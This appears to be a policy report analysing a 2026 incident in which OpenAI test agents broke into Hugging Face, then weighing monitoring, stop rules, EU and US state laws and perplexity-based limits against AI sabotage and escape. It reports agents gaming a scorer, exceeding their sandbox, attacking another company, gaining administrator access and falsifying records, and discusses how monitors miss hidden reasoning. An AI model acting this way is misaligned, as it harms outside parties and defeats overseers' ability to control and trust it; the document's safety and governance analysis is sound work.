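In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another.

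According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in public use.

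The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

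Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. A few refused, and some objected to particular tactics.

The attack followed several warnings, which OpenAI set out in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
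|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages through a shared software service and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents taking the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
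| 4–5 July | The agents' activity put the service out of action, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access | Staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not detect this until later |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off their access, then disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
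| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert, so OpenAI's response did not shorten it. The alert came from agents' activity inside OpenAI, where other agents had meanwhile gained administrator access to a research cluster. Staff linked this activity to the attack when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and the two companies compared evidence. By then the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken some private data and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or services.

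#### Which safeguards were missing

OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The test also lacked three other protections that OpenAI had: the detailed instructions that steer models in its products, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen, and a monitor that reads models' chains of thought, meaning their written reasoning. OpenAI ran the monitor on many training runs and most internal coding work.

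That left the isolation of the test environment as the main barrier. OpenAI had tested the isolation, but it relied on a supporting service with undiscovered flaws. A bow-tie diagram should reveal this situation, where there is one strong-looking barrier before the event and very little after it.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the test, locked away the research model's weights and paused some training of models it planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes longer-term changes. The company tightened the isolation of its research systems and began to require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It also began training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task seems impossible.

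Under the clearest new rule, when the monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Carlucci and colleagues could not find these responsibilities, among others, in developers' public documents.

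### The limits of the outside inquiry

METR and Redwood Research spent their six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited the three investigators back after they pointed out gaps in the evidence. Their set of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. The extra access greatly improved the inquiry but depended on the company's goodwill.

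OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what was noted in the report. It also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. METR stood by its findings, but a public investigator with legal powers would not face the same pressure.

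The AI agents that did much of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate deception by these agents but was not confident that it would have noticed any. The evidence was also imperfect, because the agents being studied had falsified the record of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments.

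The most important limit of METR's inquiry for testing interventions is its scope. METR did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how the company had handled the incident or whether its planned changes would work. The inquiry provides independent evidence of what the agents did, but the evidence of what would have stopped them comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### Which interventions would have made a difference

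An analyst can still test measures against the incident by asking whether each one would have prevented the attack, revealed it sooner or ended it sooner. The table gives a judgement for eight measures.

| Measure | Prevented it? | Revealed it sooner? | Ended it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit before public release | No | No | No |
| Outside review of the test environment | Possibly | Only if review continued during the test | Only if reviewers could stop the test |
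| Removing tasks that may be impossible | Possibly | No | No |
| Using customer safeguards during the test | Possibly | Probably | Probably |
| Monitoring agents' reasoning, with staff on call | Yes, if staff had acted in time | Probably | Yes, if staff had acted |
| Stopping after a warning until someone explains it | Possibly | No | Yes, once a warning came |
| Reporting near misses to a regulator | Only if the regulator had acted | Possibly | Possibly |
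| A fast channel for companies to compare evidence | No | Possibly, by up to three days | Not the attack on Hugging Face |

An audit before public release was one of the leading measures in the 2024 survey, but it would not have helped here. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack, and the attack happened during a test. The review duty from the ordered test would at least have applied in time if it had been redrafted to cover testing. Reviewers might have questioned why so many agents shared access to one service, but they might well have missed the service's flaws, as OpenAI and the service's developer had.

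The case for chain-of-thought monitoring is stronger than for the other interventions. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, about nine days earlier than the real alert. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But an alert only helps if someone acts on it, and when staff received one on 27 June, they correctly traced it to the agents and let the test continue.

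A rule to stop after such a warning would therefore have mattered as much as better detection. But stopping alone would not have been enough. Staff took the service offline on 5 July, and agents found another way out within a day of the tests resuming. The staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about without understanding why the agents were looking for them. A stronger rule would require someone to explain the agents' behaviour, as well as the technical fault, before the test could restart.

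OpenAI also found that its usual product instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during this test. But that reduction applies to each agent, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of attempting a break-in. If the safeguards cut this to 0.01%, the chance that at least one agent tries is still 63%. One attempt may be enough to start a larger attack, since in July a single agent set up the main message board and more than 50 others joined within hours. The safeguards might also have kept the models from showing their full abilities, which would have defeated part of the test's purpose.

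Removing tasks that no model had solved might have taken away much of the motive. This would be easy, but a test without very hard tasks is less informative about the most capable models, and people can't always tell in advance which tasks are impossible. Training agents to give up safely addresses the same motive and would also help when agents aren't being tested. It is not yet known whether that training works when an agent has strong reasons to finish a task.

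The result for incident reporting, the other favourite in the survey, is less certain. The events of May and June were near misses that such a scheme should collect, and a regulator that received similar reports from several developers might have seen a pattern. But people inside OpenAI already had much of the information, and it did not reach those who needed it. A report to a regulator with no analysts and no power to order a pause would not have helped either.

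Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. If the two companies had compared technical evidence that day, OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they gained wider access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The delay supports setting up a fast channel between companies. It also supports the RAND players' demand for faster attribution, although here the solution was for two companies to talk to each other.

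### Hindsight and the limits of one case

A reader of the timeline knows which warnings mattered, but the staff on call in June did not, and they probably had other alerts to deal with. To judge a monitor fairly, an analyst needs to know how often it flags harmless work as well as whether it would have caught this attack. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 1,000, 50,000 runs produce 50 false alarms. After investigating dozens of false alarms, staff may be quick to dismiss a real one.

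Testing a monitor on the incident that inspired it also makes the monitor look better than it is. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its own investigation, so they should do well on the same kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's builders had never seen.

Reviewers can reduce hindsight bias in a similar way. An organiser could give experienced security staff the evidence that OpenAI had on 27 June, mixed with evidence from harmless alerts, and ask which tests they would stop. If they stopped this test but let most of the harmless ones continue, the warning was clear enough to base a rule on. If they stopped nearly everything, the rule would interrupt many harmless tests. If they let this one continue as well, a new rule about authority to stop would not have helped without better information.

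A measure that passes this retrospective test may still fail on another pathway. The agents in July were trying to get a better score on an assigned task, whereas the agent in the sabotage example has a lasting aim of its own. The July agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer but did little to hide their reasoning, so a monitor could have caught them. Their activity was also conspicuous, since it crashed a service. An agent that made one small change to its successor's training code, and left its motive out of its written reasoning, might trigger none of the same alarms.

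It would also be a mistake to reject a measure just because it would not have helped in July. Checks by cloud companies would probably have failed then, because the agents used computers that a legitimate customer had already rented, but such checks might still stop an escaped model that tried to rent its own. We also can't estimate from one incident how often agents would join an attack, because the 700 that joined this one were responding to the same messages and so are not independent cases.

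Agents tested by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute also reached real targets during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Together with this case, these incidents give regulators good reason to cover internal testing as well as public release, since rules that begin at release would not have covered any of them. They give much weaker reason to choose one monitoring method, because the organisations' tests, models and mistakes were different.

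## Testing existing laws and codes against the pathways

By December 2026, the European Union and California had rules in force for developers of the most capable AI models. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and a bill in the U.S. Senate would have the federal government test such models itself. All five texts predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of their firmest duties begin when a developer releases a model, but sabotage and escape can start while only the developer is using it.

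| Instrument | Status | Whom it binds | Main trigger | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Providers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Placing a model on the EU market, with lighter duties throughout its life | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Releasing a model; some duties cover internal use | $1 million per violation |
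| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Proposal | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Releasing a model | None; the minimum is $1 million a day |

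A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for one violation in California. If regulators caught one breach in five, the expected fine would be at most $60 million in the EU and $200,000 in California. California's expected fine is too small to deter a company of that size by itself, although bad publicity might.

### The EU AI Act and the Code of Practice

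The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. CSET lists four duties: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating its systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The Code of Practice turns these into procedures. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. A company that does not sign must meet the same duties in some other way.

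*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories of the Code. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, Google and Mistral AI also voiced support, while Meta said it would not sign.

Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must write scenarios of how it could materialise. They must consider the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances, such as its tools and the degree of human oversight. None of the US state laws comes as close to requiring a threat model of loss of control.

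In the sabotage example, the capability is writing code that reviewers misread, the propensity is deceiving them, and the affordance is permission to edit the successor's training code. A conscientious developer that considered all three together would probably find the pathway, but a less conscientious one could satisfy the same duty with a scenario about a model escaping to the internet, without mentioning training code.

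The company then compares its estimate of each risk with tiers that it set in advance. CSET notes that this prevents a company from relaxing its standards just before a launch, although the company still chooses the standards. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, which suits a risk such as help with biological weapons better than it suits sabotage. If two developers had equally capable agents but only one developer gave its agent access to training code, tiers based on capability alone would put both agents in the same tier, although only one could sabotage that code.

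Timing is another weakness. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires a developer to complete a full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market. The developer must also run lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. These can depend on development stages or affordances, so a developer could require an evaluation whenever an agent gains new permissions, which would come before the dangerous step in the sabotage example. But the Code leaves that choice to the developer, and the lighter evaluations need not meet its standards for full ones.

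The EU rules address escape more directly. The duty to secure the model covers the start of that pathway, because the Code treats the model itself as a possible insider threat. However, the duty does not cover a copy running on someone else's computers.

#### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that it could also withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

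So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's incidents. The Office had already received documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily, but found them insufficient.

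Staffing limits how much the Office can do with the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the duties, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years.

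A recall is also a poor remedy for sabotage. It would take a compromised successor off the EU market, but the developer could keep using it for internal research and might let it write the training code for the next model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, points out that a provider can also say it has shut one model down and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its provider solves the problem, which would help against escape. The equivalent for sabotage would be an order to keep agents away from training code, and nobody has yet tested whether the Commission could issue one.

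#### Which incidents developers must report

The duty to report depends on the term "serious incident", which legislators defined for finished AI systems and never adapted to the models inside them. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the think tank LawAI, argues that the attack on Hugging Face could fall outside all these categories, because "property" appears to mean physical objects.

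The Commission's guidelines fill part of the gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. They give "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as an example, so a developer should report an escape even if the escaped copy has not yet hurt anyone. Tampering with training code could also count as a breach "related to the model", but this is less clear because the agent in the sabotage example had permission to propose changes and took nothing out of the company. The guidelines also do not bind the courts.

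OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that the Act required a report. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the omission. It recommends that the Office specify which attacks by models are reportable, and include near misses that reveal a material increase in risk.

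### California's SB 53

SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this report must summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes a legislative finding that catastrophic risks come from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with loss of control as one example.

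The requirement to follow the framework gives the law some preventive force. If a developer promises that two engineers will approve every change an agent makes to training code, skipping the second approval breaks state law. But the requirement also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. The law sets no minimum number of reviewers, so it doesn't require a developer to have any unless the developer has promised them.

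SB 53 also covers internal use, which makes it more relevant to sabotage than a law that covers only products. The framework has to address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, unless they set another reasonable schedule. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. Secrecy keeps details of a company's monitoring from attackers, but it also prevents METR and other outside critics from checking the sabotage analysis unless the developer shares it with them.

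#### Critical safety incidents

Suppose the developer's monitor catches the agent altering training code. Three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident apply only after physical harm has happened, as LawAI points out in its recommendations for amending the law. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI argues that no developer can make that judgement with confidence. A company that saw the altered code as a small fault found in time could decide in good faith not to report it.

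Even a filed report would reveal little. The developer has to include only a brief description of the incident, when it happened, why it is reportable and whether internal use played a part. The Office of Emergency Services has no specific power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. An escaped copy of a model might also go unreported, because theft of its weights is reportable only if it causes death or injury.

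Employees could fill some of these gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law requires internal reporting channels and protects any employee who reports a breach of it. If there is no breach, the law protects reports of a catastrophic risk only when they come from staff whose job involves managing critical safety incidents. An engineer from another team who noticed the altered code might not qualify. No whistleblower rule helps if the tampering succeeds, because nobody at the company knows there is anything to report.

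#### California's planned changes

Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the summer's incidents by signing *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in September. According to LawAI, the order directs state agencies to recommend amendments, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers cases like the Hugging Face attack. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that it revives parts of a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. On 18 November, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

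LawAI's proposed wording could change the result for the sabotage example. It would make any circumvention of a developer's controls by its model reportable, even if no one is harmed, so the developer would have to report the agent that the monitor caught. LawAI would also apply the duty to every foundation model of a covered developer, since more efficient training may soon produce dangerous models below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Its proposals would let the state compel records and testimony, and require developers to keep evidence for five years.

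Most of these changes would improve what the state learns after someone has discovered the tampering. Only one, a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, would directly affect the chance of discovering it. LawAI includes this duty to remove a perverse incentive, since a company that only has to report incidents has less to report if it looks less carefully. The duty may be the most valuable of the proposals for the sabotage pathway, even though it is a supplement to another proposal.

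### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026. The amended act closely follows California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). However, New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The shorter deadline could matter after a model escapes, when an outside company such as a cloud provider might still be able to cut off a copy. It does not help with tampering that the developer has not discovered or does not regard as an incident.

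Illinois also requires reports within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two. Developers will have to publish redacted audit reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes.

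The audit resembles the hypothetical review duty tested earlier, but it would probably reduce the risk of sabotage by less because it doesn't examine an agent's permissions throughout the agent's work. An Illinois auditor checks once a year whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means whether it has followed its own framework. If the framework requires a second approval for changes to training code, the auditor can sample the records to check that those approvals happened. But a company whose framework doesn't mention training code could pass even if an agent had unlimited access to that code.

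A yearly audit can also miss a short period of danger. An agent that gains wider permissions in March and alters the code in April could finish long before an audit the following January. The auditor might still find the change, depending on how complete the developer's records are.

All three state laws are politically vulnerable. The federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An analyst should check whether Congress has overridden these laws before relying on any of the effects described here.

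### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios, among other dangers. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

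This would act on a step that the state laws barely affect. One safeguard in the sabotage pathway is a set of tests that the agent neither wrote nor ran. Government testers could provide those tests if they kept them secret and had full access to the successor. They would also have no product launch to protect, and could compare models from several companies.

The bill's ban comes late for this pathway because it applies only when a system is released outside the developer, so a company could use a compromised successor for its own research indefinitely. The Department could request material about the successor, but would first have to know it existed. Testing would also take skill, because a model may recognise a test and behave well. A pass from the government might then do harm by giving false reassurance. Testers therefore have reason to examine the training code and data as well as the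 finished model, and the bill's access powers would allow this.

### Results for the three pathways

The table below labels a rule "prevents" if obeying it would make a step less likely, "detects" if it would help someone discover the step in time to act, and "informs" if it mainly gives officials or the public better evidence for later decisions.

| Instrument | Sabotage | Escape | Gradual handover |
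|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Prevents, if the developer's scenarios include it and the Act covers the agent | Prevents the start; informs afterwards | Does nothing if the systems are obedient |
| SB 53 | Prevents what the developer's framework promises to prevent; otherwise informs | Same at the start; informs if someone is hurt or the model's deception qualifies | Does nothing |
| RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with faster reports | Does nothing |
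| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53; may detect from 2028 | As SB 53, with faster reports and audits of promised security | Does nothing |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Detects a hidden aim before release, if the tests work | Informs about models able to escape | Does nothing if the systems are obedient |

The last column is almost empty because all five instruments regulate the companies that build models, while the handover happens in the organisations that use them. The EU AI Act's separate rules on high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, come closest to covering the benefits agency example, because they will require human oversight of systems that help decide who receives public benefits. But a person can supervise a system competently while the agency loses everyone who could do the work without it.

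Each entry for sabotage depends on a condition that the developer controls or that nobody has tested. Adding up the rules is also misleading because they, like safeguards, can share a weakness. A developer covered by all three state laws would publish similar documents for each, based on the same internal analysis. If that analysis omitted the corruption of training data, all three sets of documents would too.

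### Which duties apply before release

The sabotage pathway can do most of its damage during internal deployment. Apollo Research expects that future systems will be available first, and perhaps only, to the company that built them. The table covers the sabotage example from the agent's first access to the release of its successor, under the two sets of rules in force.

| What happens | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 |
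|---|---|---|
| The agent gains permission to edit training code | A lighter evaluation, if the developer has made new permissions a trigger point | A risk review, if the developer's framework provides for one |
| The altered code runs and nobody notices | Continuing assessment, which may not extend to the training code | The next summary to the state, based on whatever the developer assessed |
| The monitor catches the agent | A report, if the tampering counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | A report, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
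| The developer releases the successor | A full risk assessment beforehand | A published report on the model |

Only the last row contains a duty without a condition or equivalent loophole, and by that stage the altered code has already taken effect. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) identifies the same gap and argues that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

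MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, apply Toh's point to the summer's incidents. They argue that the danger arose from badly designed experiments, before any outsider had access to the models, and want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based protocols for AI research. Their description does not fit every agent, since some of those that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two days earlier. But their proposal does not depend on the models being unreleased, because a protocol could set conditions for running the experiment itself, such as limits on what an agent can reach, and so would apply before the dangerous step.

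#### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal models

The Commission told Soares that its rules apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers on a model that a company is still testing. The Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company never releases.

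The sabotage example involves two models, and the Act may treat them differently. If the agent is a research model that the developer never intends to sell, the Act may not cover it when read narrowly. The successor is easier to cover because the developer plans to release it. LawAI cites a view that the duties apply throughout the development of any model intended for the EU market, although the Commission cannot enforce them until the launch. On that view, the developer would have to manage the risks of the successor's training, and would almost certainly have to ask who wrote the training code. The AI Office could make this explicit in its guidelines by adding "AI systems that can alter the model's training" to the list of what a risk scenario must address.

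That route would not cover an agent that sabotages a purely internal successor, or one that distorts safety research without touching any particular model. In the Hugging Face attack, an internal model did most of the damage, but LawAI thinks the involvement of Sol, a public model, probably gave OpenAI a more natural reason to report the attack. The legal duty to report would have been much less certain if every agent had happened to run on the internal model. LawAI proposes requiring reports about internal models whenever the effects reach the EU, but it is unsure whether the present Act allows this.

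For California, LawAI proposes replacing the summaries of internal-use assessments with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk and on automated AI research. Developers would also have to update the state within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level they last reported. At present, the state receives summaries only of the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer can reveal less by assessing less. An internal agent's permissions may change every week, so the 24-hour update is at least as important as the quarterly report.

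### Disclosure rules and who grades the threat model

Supporters of disclosure rules argue that governments don't yet know enough to prescribe safeguards in detail. In comments on the draft report that preceded SB 53, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) welcomed "evidence-seeking policy", meaning measures that reveal the information regulators need. Disclosure rules are also easier to adapt. A law that required a particular kind of monitor in 2025 might now require an obsolete one, whereas a developer can revise its framework as soon as it learns something. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025).

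Public disclosure has already proved useful for threat modelling. METR was able to read Anthropic's argument about automated research and point out that it skipped a stage. The gap might have remained if Anthropic had kept the analysis private. But informed outsiders need to see enough detail to find such gaps, and the EU Code does little to ensure that they do. CSET notes that signatories have to publish summaries only if a model might pose more risk than those already on the market, and then only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

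The main objection is that developers write their own threat models, set the level of acceptable risk, run most of the tests and decide whether their AI models have passed. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", but that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. It adds that the bill's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, included mandatory audits, a regulatory board and prohibitions on deployment.

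The objection is strong for loss of control because there is less outside evidence to show a developer that its assessment is wrong. If a developer underestimates how far its model helps with cyberattacks, criminals will eventually expose the mistake, but sabotage it underestimates may leave no trace. Several of the instruments address part of the problem. Under the Illinois audit, an auditor checks whether a developer kept its promises but doesn't have to judge whether they were the right ones. California's new scheme for certifying independent verification organisations, which Newsom signed in September, could produce reviewers qualified to make that judgement. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would move much of the assessment from developers to a testing body that does not exist yet.

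A less demanding improvement would keep disclosure but stop developers from leaving pathways out. A regulator could publish a short list of pathways that every framework must address, and require the developer to state, for each step, which safeguard it relies on and what evidence it has that the safeguard works. The list could include changes to a successor's training code, corruption of its training data, and interference with its tests. A developer with no check on training data would have to say so, and could be penalised for a false statement. The regulator could update the list without new legislation, much as LawAI wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to add categories of reportable incident.

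With such a list, a developer would still assess its own evidence, so the list would work best where an auditor could demand the underlying records. It would also need to allow for pathways the regulator had not anticipated.

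## Testing development limits, permission rules and emergency plans

Most of the duties in force require developers to assess risks and disclose what they find. Some proposals would intervene more directly. Development limits would stop companies from building more capable systems until they could control them. Permission rules would restrict what a system can do while people use it, and emergency plans would prepare people to respond when they start to lose control of a system.

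### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) says the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

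The proposed measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one). To measure perplexity, testers take fresh text and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

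perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures its models' loss and perplexity on its internal source code. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of roughly 2.7. By the time OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics, the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of roughly 2.1.

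Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, a measure of prediction such as perplexity could track general ability better than training compute, the measure current laws use. A developer with more efficient methods can build a stronger model with the same compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that a METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in favour of perplexity.

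The measure does not predict which abilities will appear at which score. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 without knowing what they will be. Pachocki also expects the main ways of auditing alignment to get less reliable as models improve. This uncertainty is a good reason to stop and check, but it also means nobody can say whether a limit at 0.70 would come before or after the dangerous step. In the sabotage example, an agent with a loss of 0.75 might already write training code well enough to tamper with it.

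### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and rewards a model for outputs that score well, so the pretraining loss does not reflect its effects.

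There is strong evidence that loss does not capture some important abilities. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. A limit on loss alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around the scale of pretraining would face this problem as companies turned to other methods.

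Kaplan also thinks that heavier reliance on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". This is plausible, since models trained on a score can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do. Pachocki's proposal partly addresses this concern, because it would base limits on "perplexity and other measurements". A second limit could cover a model's abilities after all its training, but it would have to rely on tests that a model may recognise.

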